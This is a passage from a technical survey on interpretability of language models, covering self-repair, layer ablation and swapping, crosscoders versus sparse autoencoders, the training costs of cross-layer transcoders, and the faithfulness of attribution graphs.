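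Another part of self-repair comes from erasure. Some MLP layers partly cancel what earlier components have written, so when an earlier component writes less, they cancel less. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* traces this effect to a small number of neurons. McGrath and colleagues had already seen late MLPs lower the score of the most likely token, which would have a similar effect.

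The 2024 work concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, disagree. They argue that the "repair" is already going on before anyone removes anything. Their formula for the effect of a later unit $r$ is

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

Here $\lambda$ is the signed strength of the contrast that an intervention changes, such as the difference between a prompt and an altered version of it. $\mathrm{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes without that contrast, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly the unit responds to the contrast. A unit whose response opposes the signal is a counterweight. An ablation is one value of $\lambda$, and the counterweight responds the same way there as at any other value.

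The repair of 1.2 in the example could come from a counterweight that cancels 60% of what layer 12 writes, or from a backup that stays off unless layer 12 fails. Researchers can tell the two apart by strengthening the layer as well as removing it. The table gives the change in the final logit compared with the normal run.

| Layer 12 contributes | With a backup | With a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
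| 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 2.0 (normal) | 0 | 0 |
| 4.0 | +2.0 | +0.8 |

Removing the layer gives the same result in both cases, while doubling its output separates them.

Ahmad and colleagues tested the formula on a task where models give verdicts on factual statements, using one model each from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. It fitted 68 of the 81 downstream directions they examined. In those cases, the apparent redundancy is a sequence in which a later component reads an earlier one's output and pushes against it. Amplification works the same way, except that the later component pushes in the same direction as the earlier one. The evidence covers one kind of task, and 13 directions didn't fit, so some self-repair may still come from real backups. None of these effects requires features to share neurons.

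### Deleting and swapping whole layers

A cruder test of how much layers depend on each other is to remove one or change their order. Image-recognition researchers had done this with residual networks, which, like transformers, add each layer's output to a running sum. Removing a single layer usually did little harm to those networks, but it did harm networks without the running sum. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* repeated the experiment on a transformer, apparently for the first time. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other made the model's predictions almost imperceptibly worse.

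Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones in several families of language models, without retraining. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. Changes to the first and last layers did the most damage. From this and other experiments, Lad and colleagues propose that inference has four stages. The first layers combine tokens into words and phrases, and the next build up features of the text. Later layers turn these features into predictions, and the last ones remove features that would only add noise to the output.

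This suggests a sequence of stages, with a good deal of freedom inside each stage. That is roughly what one would expect if neighbouring layers were almost parallel branches, as Lindsey and colleagues describe them. Swapping two layers that ignore each other's output changes nothing, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. But other layers can be swapped too. If layers 1 and 2 add $f_1$ and $f_2$ to the stream, and these are small, the swap changes the result by approximately

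$$J_1 f_2 - J_2 f_1 ,$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ describe how each layer's output responds to a small change in its input. This is zero if neither layer responds to the other, but also if their responses are equal.

Amplification is a simple case of the second kind. In the contract example, layer 2 multiplies the feature by 2.5 and layer 3 by 1.8, and the product is the same in either order. The table shows the feature's final strength after several interventions, assuming that an amplifying layer multiplies whatever it receives and that, under joint construction, each layer computes its share from information available from the start.

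| Intervention | Joint construction | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Swap layers 2 and 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Delete layer 3 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Swap layers 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Delete layer 1 | 0.80 | 0 |

Experiments on layers 2 and 3 hardly distinguish the two explanations. Only experiments that involve layer 1, where the feature originates, distinguish them clearly. In a real model, different features originate at different layers, so an average over ordinary text mixes many cases where the experiment involves the feature's layer of origin with many where it doesn't.

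The table also shows why swapping and deleting can give different results about how redundant a layer is. A swap keeps both layers' contributions, while a deletion loses one. *No Free Swap* (2026) makes the general point that apparent redundancy depends on the test. Its results for GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, use the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change. Swapping neighbouring layers produced an average divergence below 0.10 for 22 of the 23 pairs. The lowest was 0.036, for layers 4 and 5, and the exception was the first two layers, at 2.60. If the divergence uses natural logarithms and compares the original predictions with the new ones, words that the original model would produce would keep a geometric average of about 96% of their probability after swapping layers 4 and 5, and about 7% after swapping the first two layers.

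Layers 3 to 12 formed a cluster in which even non-neighbouring layers were fairly interchangeable. *No Free Swap* suggests that the middle layers repeat roughly the same kind of refinement. If so, they would be functionally redundant, meaning that several layers could substitute for one another. But this is a hypothesis about what the layers do, and the swaps measure only the model's output. Even for layers 4 and 5, the divergence reached 0.25 on some prompts, so layer order may matter for particular computations even when it makes little difference on average.

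Deleting a layer could badly damage a model's recall of rare facts without affecting these averages. If one layer were essential to recalling a few thousand facts about athletes, deleting it would hardly change the accuracy on ordinary text, where most words have nothing to do with athletes. Self-repair can also hide a deleted layer's contribution, just as it hides 1.2 of the 2.0 logits from layer 12. The deletion experiments therefore show that models can do without most single layers for most predictions, but not that those layers were doing nothing or that they share a computation.

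### Has anyone found cross-layer superposition?

None of these experiments demonstrates cross-layer superposition in a trained language model. Factual recall comes closest, because many neurons in several layers contribute to one answer. But adding up contributions across layers isn't enough to show superposition. Shi and colleagues require that the features' directions overlap and that one decoder can still read each feature to within a stated error. Finding one neuron that helps with two facts isn't enough either, since neurons can respond to several features without superposition.

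In superposition across layers, features must overlap in the combined activations of several layers. A decoder that reads all these layers should recover a feature that no single-layer decoder can. This alone would be weak evidence, since a decoder with more inputs can also average out noise. Researchers would also need to show that the features outnumber the neurons they share and that the layers contribute independently. Otherwise the later layers might only be amplifying the first layer's contribution, as seems to happen with the Copenhagen and Denmark latents in per-layer transcoders.

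Researchers would also have to show that later parts of the model read the combined signal. Cammarata now thinks that they did not do so for the car feature. Shi and colleagues likewise make their stronger claims about features only when researchers have intervened on the feature and measured the change in behaviour.

The athlete lookup would be a good place to try this, because it involves only five MLP layers and a known group of later attention heads reads the result. An experimenter could fit one decoder to all five layers and one to each layer separately, then remove the shares layer by layer and see whether those heads respond to the sum. The experimenter would also need to re-examine the paths between the layers. Google DeepMind found a drop when it cut them, so any shared computation there is mixed with steps that depend on each other.

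## What jointly trained dictionaries recover and what they cost

When a feature persists across layers, separate dictionaries each learn a copy of it, so a dictionary trained on many layers could be useful even if cross-layer superposition is rare. Anthropic found that a crosscoder describes a whole model with far fewer active latents than separate SAEs. But a 2026 study found that standard crosscoders reconstruct activations less accurately than SAEs, and that crosscoder latents depend on only about two layers on average. Each crosscoder latent also takes much more compute to train.

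### One crosscoder against 18 SAEs

Lindsey and colleagues trained an acausal crosscoder, in which every latent reads from and helps reconstruct all layers, on the residual stream of an 18-layer model. They compared it with 18 SAEs, one per layer. They rescaled each layer's activations so that all layers counted about equally, and used the same sparsity coefficient for both methods. For each compute budget, they searched for the best dictionary size and training length.

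A fair comparison between crosscoders and SAEs is hard to define. A crosscoder latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector for every layer, so in an 18-layer model, training it takes as much computation as training 18 SAE latents. A crosscoder with 10,000 latents needs the same computation as 18 SAEs with 10,000 latents each, which have 180,000 latents in total.

| Held equal | Measured | Result |
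|---|---|---|
| Total number of latents | Loss, summed over layers | Crosscoder much better |
| Training computation | Loss, summed over layers | SAEs better, by a factor of about 2 in computation at large budgets |
| Training computation | Reconstruction error and number of active latents in the whole model | Crosscoder much better |

The first result shows that the layers have a lot in common, which separate SAEs relearn at each layer. With equal computation, the SAEs do better because they can have many more latents. But the crosscoder needs only twice the computation to match them, even though each of its latents takes 18 times as much computation as an SAE latent. If both methods train for equally long, each crosscoder latent must be replacing about nine SAE latents.

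The last row depends partly on how one counts, because a feature that is active at all 18 layers counts once for the crosscoder and 18 times for the SAEs. The crosscoder gets no such advantage in the loss. The shorter list helps someone who has to read the description of the whole model, but not someone who wants the best account of a single layer.

Lindsey and colleagues did not systematically test how interpretable crosscoder latents were. The latents seemed to them about as interpretable as those of SAEs, and the ones that peaked at one layer seemed similar to the latents of that layer's own SAE.

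They also tried to save computation by giving each latent a window of neighbouring layers to read and rebuild. A window of one layer gives ordinary SAEs, and a window of 18 gives the full crosscoder. The loss fell at a fairly even rate as the window widened from one layer to 18. If most features spanned about four layers, it should have fallen quickly up to a window of four and then levelled off. A windowed crosscoder did about as well as a smaller full crosscoder trained with the same computation. No window size kept most of the benefit while using only a fraction of the computation.

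Lindsey and colleagues' weakly causal crosscoder, in which each latent takes input from one layer and reconstructs that layer and all later ones, used computation slightly more efficiently than the full crosscoder but slightly less efficiently than separate SAEs. It needed three to four times as many latents as the full crosscoder to perform equally well. Most of its computation goes into the decoders, which they ran without code that skips inactive latents. They thought it might outperform separate SAEs at equal computation if such code were used.

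### How many layers does a latent depend on?

A latent with long decoder vectors at many layers helps to rebuild many layers, but its activation may still depend on only one of them. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured the two things separately. Let $N_i^\ell$ be the length of latent $i$'s decoder vector at layer $\ell$. Its norm coherence is

$$c_i^{\mathrm{norm}} = \frac{\sum_\ell N_i^\ell}{\max_\ell N_i^\ell},$$

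which is 1 if the latent writes to a single layer and equals the number of layers if it writes to all of them equally.

Functional coherence has the same form but uses the effect of each layer on the latent's activation. Let $z_i(x)$ be the activation on input $x$, and $z_i(x_{\setminus\ell})$ the activation after an experimenter sets layer $\ell$'s part of the input to zero. Then

$$S_i^\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\left|\frac{z_i(x) - z_i(x_{\setminus\ell})}{z_i(x) + \epsilon}\right|\right], \qquad c_i^{\mathrm{func}} = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^\ell}{\max_\ell S_i^\ell},$$

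where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The measure makes sense only on inputs where the latent is active. Elsewhere the denominator is close to zero, and any activation that appears after the change would produce an enormous ratio.

Suppose a latent receives contributions of 6, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 from four layers, with no offset, so its activation is 8. Its decoder vectors all have length 1.

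| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the activation | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Activation without this layer | 2 | 7 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Relative change | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| Decoder length | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The norm coherence is 4/1 = 4, the highest possible value. The relative changes add up to 1, so the functional coherence is 1/0.75, or about 1.33. An analyst who looked only at the decoder would think the latent draws on four layers, even though three quarters of its activation comes from one.

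The latent's threshold also affects the score. With an offset of −7.6, the activation would be 0.4, and setting any one of the four layers to zero would switch the latent off. Every relative change would then be 1, and the functional coherence would be 4, even though the contributions are unchanged.

Demou and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the residual stream after each of eight consecutive layers in the middle of each model, so norm coherence and functional coherence both range from 1 to 8. On Pythia-410M, the standard crosscoder's norm coherence averaged above 7, but its functional coherence averaged about 2.

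The high norm coherence is probably partly due to the training method. Demou and colleagues used BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest latents in a batch of tokens (here an average of 64 per token) and does not penalise decoder lengths. Small decoder vectors at extra layers can therefore remain, whereas the penalty in Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder pushes them towards zero. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes crosscoders trained on layers 12 and 16 of Pythia-1.4B. With ReLU and a weak penalty, about 7% of the latents appeared to belong only to layer 12 and 21% only to layer 16, but with TopK none appeared to belong to a single layer. A similar problem occurs in crosscoders that compare two models, where a penalty on activations can split a shared feature into separate latents (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, *Delta-Crosscoder*, 2026).

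### Shared factors and hidden layers

Demou and colleagues trace the low functional coherence to two properties of the standard design. A latent's vectors at different layers are separate, unlinked parameters, and the loss does not depend on how many layers an activation relies on. Their alternative, the factorised masked crosscoder, changes both properties.

A standard encoder stores a separate number $E_{j,i,\ell}$ for each coordinate $j$ of the stream, latent $i$ and layer $\ell$. The factorised encoder computes this number from three small matrices,

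$$E_{j,i,\ell} = \mathrm{Tr}\big(A_j\, B_i\, C_\ell\big),$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal entries. Only $B_i$ belongs to the individual latent. All latents use the same $A_j$ and $C_\ell$, so a training step that changes these matrices moves the vectors of every latent together. The decoder has the same form.

During training, masking sets each layer of the encoder's input to zero with 5% probability for each token, and the crosscoder must still reconstruct all eight layers. About a third of tokens have at least one masked layer. If a latent that should contribute 1 to the reconstruction reads a single layer, it loses its whole contribution on 5% of tokens, for an average squared error of 0.05. If it reads all eight layers equally, it loses only an eighth of its contribution for each masked layer, and the average squared error is about 0.008. Training therefore favours latents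 that read many layers.

Demou and colleagues tested whether the latents were useful on six classification tasks, such as sorting news articles by topic or recognising a programming language. For each task, they chose the single latent that best separated the classes and evaluated it on new examples. They report the F1 score, which is high only if the latent identifies most examples of a class with few false positives.

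| Model | Measure | Separate SAEs | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Squared error | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| | F1 (%) | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | Squared error | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| | F1 (%) | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Squared error | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| | F1 (%) | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
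| Gemma 2 2B | Squared error | 1.58 | 3.29 | 2.03 | 2.07 |
| | F1 (%) | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

The standard crosscoder had the largest error on every model, and on the three larger models it was 13 to 18 points worse than the SAEs at classification. Factorisation reduced its error by 29% to 50% and gave the best F1 scores on every model. On Gemma 2 2B, however, the SAEs reconstructed the activations more accurately.

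Demou and colleagues also asked the language model GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the tokens that activated each latent most strongly shared a meaning (for example, words for negative emotions) or only a surface pattern (for example, punctuation). The table leaves out latents that did not fall clearly into either group.

| Model | Standard crosscoder: meaning | Standard crosscoder: surface | Factorised and masked: meaning | Factorised and masked: surface |
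|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 160 | 2,948 | 2,045 | 5,934 |
| Pythia-410M | 128 | 3,184 | 1,324 | 9,074 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 399 | 8,693 | 1,195 | 8,925 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 405 | 6,624 | 3,319 | 4,153 |

The number of latents with a common meaning rises by a factor of 3 to 13. Demou and colleagues warn that an inexpensive judge like GPT-4o-mini isn't always reliable at distinguishing these latents from those without a common meaning.

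### Wider span or better training?

Drawing on more layers can't explain why the new latents do better in probing. Factorisation without masking had the best F1 score on all four models, yet on Pythia-410M it left functional coherence at about 2. Adding masking roughly doubled functional coherence but lowered F1 by 5 to 9 points.

The paper's headline results come from different versions of its method. The unmasked version improves F1 by 10 to 30 points over the standard crosscoder. The masked version doubles functional coherence, but its F1 improvement is 6 to 24 points. When Demou and colleagues raised the masking probability from 0 to 10% on Pythia-410M, functional coherence rose from about 2 to 4 and reconstruction error rose by only about 5%, but F1 fell by up to 14 points.

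The reason for the better probing is less clear. The factorised crosscoder has about as many parameters as the standard one. On Pythia-410M, each latent's own encoder matrix $B_i$ holds 302 × 27 = 8,154 numbers, compared with 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 in the standard crosscoder. Factorisation therefore barely reduces the latents' freedom, so the benefit may come mainly from easier training.

The judge's counts are consistent with this. On Pythia-410M, the judge could classify 3,312 of the standard crosscoder's 16,384 latents, but 10,398 latents in the factorised and masked crosscoder. The increase is similar on GPT-2 Small. Perhaps many latents in these standard crosscoders never learned anything useful. On the two larger models, the totals hardly differ, and the main change is in what the latents respond to. We can't tell from these counts whether masking helped, because they don't include the factorised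 crosscoder without masking.

Demou and colleagues also report that factorised latents separate the classes by a much wider margin. They measure this margin as a distance between activations, but they did not fix the lengths of the decoder vectors. Doubling a latent's activations and halving its decoder vectors would double the distance without changing the reconstruction, so part of the wider margin could be a difference in scale.

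Low functional coherence isn't necessarily a defect. Every latent in a weakly causal crosscoder or a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) scores exactly 1 because the design lets it read only one layer, though it can write to many. This is reasonable for a feature that persists in the residual stream, since reading it once is enough to reconstruct it at every layer. Even a feature that several layers build jointly can be read from one late layer, where the stream already contains the sum of their contributions. Reading more layers might still help by averaging out interference.

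The highest- and lowest-scoring latents also fit this account. In the masked crosscoder on Gemma 2 2B, a latent for US states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, while a digit detector had 1.0. The token itself shows whether it is a digit, so detecting digits hardly requires a second layer.

A crosscoder trained on MLP outputs would be a better test, because one MLP's output doesn't include the outputs of earlier MLPs. For example, a good latent for "A and B" in Bushnaq's network of ANDs should have high functional coherence.

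All these results come from eight middle layers of fairly small models, with one dictionary size, one sparsity setting and a single training run per version. Single runs can be misleading about individual latents. In the crosscoders on layers 12 and 16 described in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, about 3% to 93% of the top 50 latents reappeared with a different random seed, depending on the training method.

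### Why the two comparisons disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the two groups holding different quantities equal. Demou and colleagues' crosscoder described all eight layers with 64 active latents per token. They took the settings for their SAEs from another paper. If each SAE also had 16,384 latents with 64 active, the eight SAEs together would have 131,072 latents, with 512 active per token. This would be close to Lindsey and colleagues' comparison at equal computation, in which the SAEs also had the lower loss. In that earlier work, the crosscoder had a lower loss when the total number of latents was the same, and it gave a shorter description of the whole model. Demou and colleagues did not test either of these advantages.

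The number of latents explains the poor classification scores less well, because each task needs only one good latent. Differences in training may matter more. Lindsey and colleagues rescaled each layer separately and tuned the dictionary size and training length. The loss in *fmxcoders* averages the layers' squared errors without weighting them, so layers with larger activations would count for more unless another step rescales them. Demou and colleagues also used the same optimiser settings for every type of crosscoder, which is even-handed but may suit one design better than another. According to *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, training a crosscoder across layers was quite sensitive to the initial length of the decoder vectors.

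The standard crosscoder's low scores may therefore be partly due to poor training rather than a limit of the method. Tuning it separately on the same four models would show how much of the gap remains.

### How large a cross-layer transcoder gets

An acausal crosscoder has as many parameters as separate SAEs with the same number of latents at each layer. A CLT is larger, because a latent needs a separate decoder vector for every MLP from its own layer to the last. With $L$ layers, a stream of width $n$ and $m$ latents per layer, the parameter counts, leaving out the offsets, are

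$$P_{\mathrm{CLT}} = mn\left(L + \frac{L(L+1)}{2}\right), \qquad P_{\mathrm{per\text{-}layer}} = 2mnL .$$

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and a width of 2,304. With 16,384 latents per layer, the encoder for one layer has 2,304 × 16,384 = 37.7 million parameters. The CLT needs 26 encoders and 351 decoders of that size.

| Dictionary | Latents in total | Encoder parameters | Decoder parameters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
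| Per-layer transcoders | 425,984 | 0.98 billion | 0.98 billion | 2.0 billion |
| CLT | 425,984 | 0.98 billion | 13.2 billion | 14.2 billion |
| Acausal crosscoder | 16,384 | 0.98 billion | 0.98 billion | 2.0 billion |

The CLT is 7.25 times as large as the per-layer transcoders combined, and several times as large as the model it describes. For a model with $L$ layers, the CLT is $(L+3)/4$ times as large as the per-layer transcoders, so the ratio grows with depth and would be almost 25 at 96 layers.

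Training a dictionary takes more memory than storing the finished one. With the widely used Adam optimiser and 32-bit numbers, each parameter needs 16 bytes: four for its value, four for its gradient and eight for two running averages. That comes to about 228 GB for the CLT and 31 GB for the per-layer transcoders, excluding activations. An H100, the GPU in most of the cost estimates below, usually has 80 GB.

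### Published estimates and actual runs

*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) estimates the number of arithmetic operations in training as

$$6PD + 2ND,$$

where $P$ is the number of dictionary parameters, $D$ the number of training tokens and $N$ the number of parameters in the model. The second term is the cost of running the model to collect its activations. For a billion tokens, the first term is about $8.5 \times 10^{19}$ for the CLT in the table and $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ for the per-layer transcoders.

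Ameisen and colleagues published estimates for much larger CLTs, assuming that the GPUs run at half their maximum speed.

| Model | Latents in total | Training tokens | Operations | H100 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | $3.8 \times 10^{20}$ | 210 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | $6.9 \times 10^{21}$ | 3,844 |

The larger run needs about 18 times as many operations. The extra latents and tokens increase the count by a factor of 7.5, and the 9B model's greater depth and width increase it by another factor of 2.4. At the same speed, training on a billion tokens would take about 47 H100 hours for the CLT with 14.2 billion parameters and about 6.5 for the per-layer transcoders. These figures exclude the time needed to run the model.

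Actual training runs can take much longer than estimated. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present an open-source library for training CLTs, first released in March 2026. They trained a CLT with 65,536 latents per layer on the 16 layers of Llama-3.2-1B, using 300 million tokens. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 H100 hours. This CLT has about 20 billion parameters, so the estimate for the dictionary alone is around 20 H100 hours. Loading activations and moving data between GPUs probably account for part of the difference. Demou and colleagues needed about 42 hours on one H100 for each factorised crosscoder on just eight layers of Gemma 2 2B.

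A CLT has more parameters per latent than per-layer transcoders do, but it could still be worth using if it needs fewer latents. In the 26-layer example, per-layer transcoders with the same total number of parameters could have 118,784 latents per layer, compared with the CLT's 16,384. Ameisen and colleagues compared the two methods using the same amount of training compute. The CLTs did better on some measures and about equally well on others, even without code that skips inactive latents. They conclude that CLTs use compute at least as efficiently.

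This result seems more favourable to joint training than the crosscoder experiment, where SAEs reached the same loss with half the computation. The two results are compatible because a CLT predicts MLP outputs, its penalty rewards merging latents much more directly, and Ameisen and colleagues' measures include circuit quality.

### Making joint training cheaper

On any one token, almost all of a CLT's latents are inactive, so their decoder vectors contribute nothing. Ameisen and colleagues say that skipping them could in principle reduce the computation by a factor of up to half the number of layers, but they had not yet done this. Draye and colleagues did it in CLT-Forge, which looks up the decoder vectors of the active latents and adds only those. Early in training, too many latents are active for this to be faster than multiplying by the whole decoder, so the library switches to the lookup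 once the number is low enough. For a dictionary with 32 times as many latents per layer as the stream has dimensions, the lookup becomes faster at about 100 active latents. The Llama run reached that number a third of the way through.

Storage is another obstacle, because training needs the inputs and outputs of every MLP on hundreds of millions of tokens. For the Llama run, Draye and colleagues cut the saved activations from about 20 TB to 4 TB by storing them as 8-bit numbers and compressing the files. The conversion to 8 bits introduces a 12.5% error in the activations.

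GPUs also have to exchange data. In Ameisen and colleagues' set-up, each GPU holds some of the latents and computes their part of the prediction, and the GPUs then add up their results. Since a CLT predicts every layer's output, this traffic is multiplied by the number of layers. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, avoided most of this traffic on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers and a width of 4,096, so the predictions for one token consist of 147,456 numbers. They split the decoder differently, so that the GPUs exchange only the 360 active latents. Together with skipping inactive latents, this cut a training step on 128 GPUs from 1.03 to 0.36 seconds. If each timed step covers one batch of 8,192 tokens, their full run of 3.2 billion tokens would take about 39 hours instead of 111, not counting the time to produce the activations.

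The limit of 360 active latents applies to the whole model, so the strongest latents are used whichever layers they read. Most of the middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, had 12 to 14 each, and the last layer had fewer than one on average. This left 27.1% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained, compared with 27.6% when every layer had exactly ten. The usual JumpReLU method left 32.2% unexplained even with 452 active latents, and 41% of its latents were dead, meaning they had stopped activating. As with the crosscoders, the training method strongly affected the result.

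Adding latents reduces the remaining error slowly. Zhuo and colleagues found that doubling the number of latents lowers the unexplained variance by about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the unexplained variance would take roughly 75 times as many latents. Their CLT has 32,768 latents per layer and about 94 billion parameters, for a model with 8 billion, and they write that the resources required kept them from training a larger one.

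Sharing parameters between latents could reduce the total number of parameters. Ameisen and colleagues suggest learning one linear transformation for each pair of layers and using it for all latents, instead of giving every latent its own decoder vectors. In the 26-layer example, there are 325 pairs of different layers, and their transformations would need 1.7 billion parameters. The total would fall from 14.2 billion to about 3.7 billion, and each added latent would need no more parameters than in per-layer transcoders. But this works well only if features change direction in much the same way from layer to layer, and many of Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder latents did not.

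For now, the computation required often limits researchers to a few layers or small models. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a CLT for a chess-playing model that covers only the fourth and fifth layers, partly because of limited computing power. Google DeepMind (2025) announced a full suite of tools for every size of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters. The accompanying technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2* by McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), shows that only the single-layer dictionaries have this full coverage. The CLTs cover only the models with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, and the crosscoders cover only four layers of each model.

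McDougall and colleagues saved time by initialising these multi-layer dictionaries from trained single-layer ones. Copying latents from every layer produced many duplicates, so they went through the layers in order and, for each latent they chose, excluded the most similar latents at later layers. They measured similarity by the inner product between the earlier latent's decoder vector and the later latent's encoder vector. This matching is much like linking separate dictionaries after training.

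When a crosscoder was initialised with single-layer latents, its decoder vectors stayed fairly close to their starting directions throughout training. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that single-layer latents are good approximations to what a multi-layer dictionary needs. The result is some evidence that separate dictionaries already contain many of the features that joint training produces. But training tends to settle near its starting point, so a crosscoder initialised this way may never learn a feature that no single layer contains.

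## Whether shorter circuits describe the original model

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) are attractive mainly because they produce shorter circuits, which skip layers where a feature only persists. But a CLT's decoders can also skip layers where the model computes something. Researchers therefore need to test mechanistic faithfulness, which is how closely a replacement model's responses to interventions match the original model's.

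### From a transcoder to an attribution graph

Ameisen and colleagues trace circuits on one prompt at a time. They run the prompt through the original model, record the activations, and then replace every MLP's output with the CLT's prediction. To correct for inexact predictions, they add an error term at each layer and token position, equal to the true MLP output minus the predicted one. They also freeze two parts of the model at their recorded values: the attention patterns, which set how much each position takes from the others, and the numbers by which the normalisation steps divide the stream.

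The result is a "local replacement model", which has exactly the same activations and output as the original on that prompt. A badly trained CLT would match just as well, with larger error terms, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

An attribution graph shows how the parts of this local model influence one another. Its nodes are the token embeddings (the tokens' starting vectors), the active latents, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. With attention and normalisation frozen, one latent's direct effect on another is linear. The arrow from latent $s$ to latent $t$ has the weight

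$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} \big(W^{s,\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}\big)^{\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, W^{t}_{\mathrm{enc}} .$$

This is the activation of $s$ times the amount its decoders write along the direction that $t$ reads, as in the simpler formula for latents at one position. Latents $s$ and $t$ read at layers $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$. The matrix $J$ is new. It sums all the routes between the two latents through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. If both latents are at the same position and attention adds nothing, $J$ is the identity, and only the virtual weights between them remain.

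Suppose a latent for "lessee" has an activation of 2 at that word. For each unit of activation, it writes 0.6 at layer 1 and 0.4 at layer 2 along the direction that a "legal contract" latent reads at layer 3. The contract latent is active at the last word of the prompt, and a head in layer 3 copies information from "lessee" to that last word with an attention weight of 0.5. The arrow's weight is then 2 × 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 1.0. With some other invented inputs, the contract latent's activation breaks down as follows.

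| Input to the contract latent | Arrow | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Lessee" latent | 1.0 | 40% |
| "Clause" latent at the last word | 0.8 | 32% |
| Embedding of the last word | 0.4 | 16% |
| Error terms | 0.3 | 12% |
| Total | 2.5 | 100% |

If 2.5 is above the latent's threshold, the latent's activation is also 2.5. The graph implies that removing the "lessee" latent would lower this activation to 1.5. In the original model, the removal might also change where the head attends, an effect the graph leaves out. Error terms have no incoming arrows, so an analyst can't trace the last 12% any further.

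Both gaps can hide the most interesting step. Asked to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B", for 1945. Its graph mainly linked that answer to the label beside 1945 and did not show how the model identified the right year. According to Neuronpedia, a platform that hosts interpretability tools, the group OpenMOSS has since added interpretable attention units to replacement models. Another prompt was a request for malware with scrambled spelling. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused.

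### What the scores reward

A harder test is to run the replacement model without error terms or frozen attention. Each layer then receives the slightly wrong output of the layers before it, and the errors can compound. For an 18-layer research model, the largest CLT (10 million latents) gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts, and per-layer transcoders matched it less often.

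This figure is hard to compare with others because it depends on the choice of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues sampled short passages from a public collection of training text and kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which removed the easy cases where almost any replacement would match the original. In Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the best CLT reached 59%. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.7% for per-layer transcoders on a small Qwen-3 model, but its prompts follow fixed templates that often leave few plausible continuations.

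Ameisen and colleagues also scored the graphs themselves. They took the size of each arrow, ignoring its sign, and rescaled the arrows into each node to add up to 1. Their three measures are easiest to understand as a random walk that starts at the output token and steps backwards along the arrows, choosing each with a probability equal to its share. The walk ends when it reaches a token embedding or an error term.

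The replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at a token embedding. The average path length is the average number of steps in walks that end at one. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error terms, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. The table compares dictionaries with 10 million latents in total.

| Measure | CLT | Per-layer transcoders |
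|---|---|---|
| Average path length | 2.3 | 3.7 |
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The CLT's replacement score is much higher, mostly because its paths are shorter. If every step had the same chance of avoiding an error term, the replacement score would be roughly the completeness score raised to the power of the path length. That gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 for the CLT and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 for the per-layer transcoders, close to the reported scores. The CLT therefore explains each step only about as well as the per-layer transcoders do. Skipping a real computation would raise the replacement score just as much as removing a duplicate.

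In image models, CLTs have not been better replacements. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained both kinds of transcoder on a 12-layer version of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They replaced the MLPs with the transcoders at all token positions and measured how often the model labelled images correctly.

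| Dataset | Original | Last 5 layers: per-layer | Last 5 layers: CLT | All 12 layers: per-layer | All 12 layers: CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.7% | 61.1% | 62.1% | 53.9% | 51.1% |
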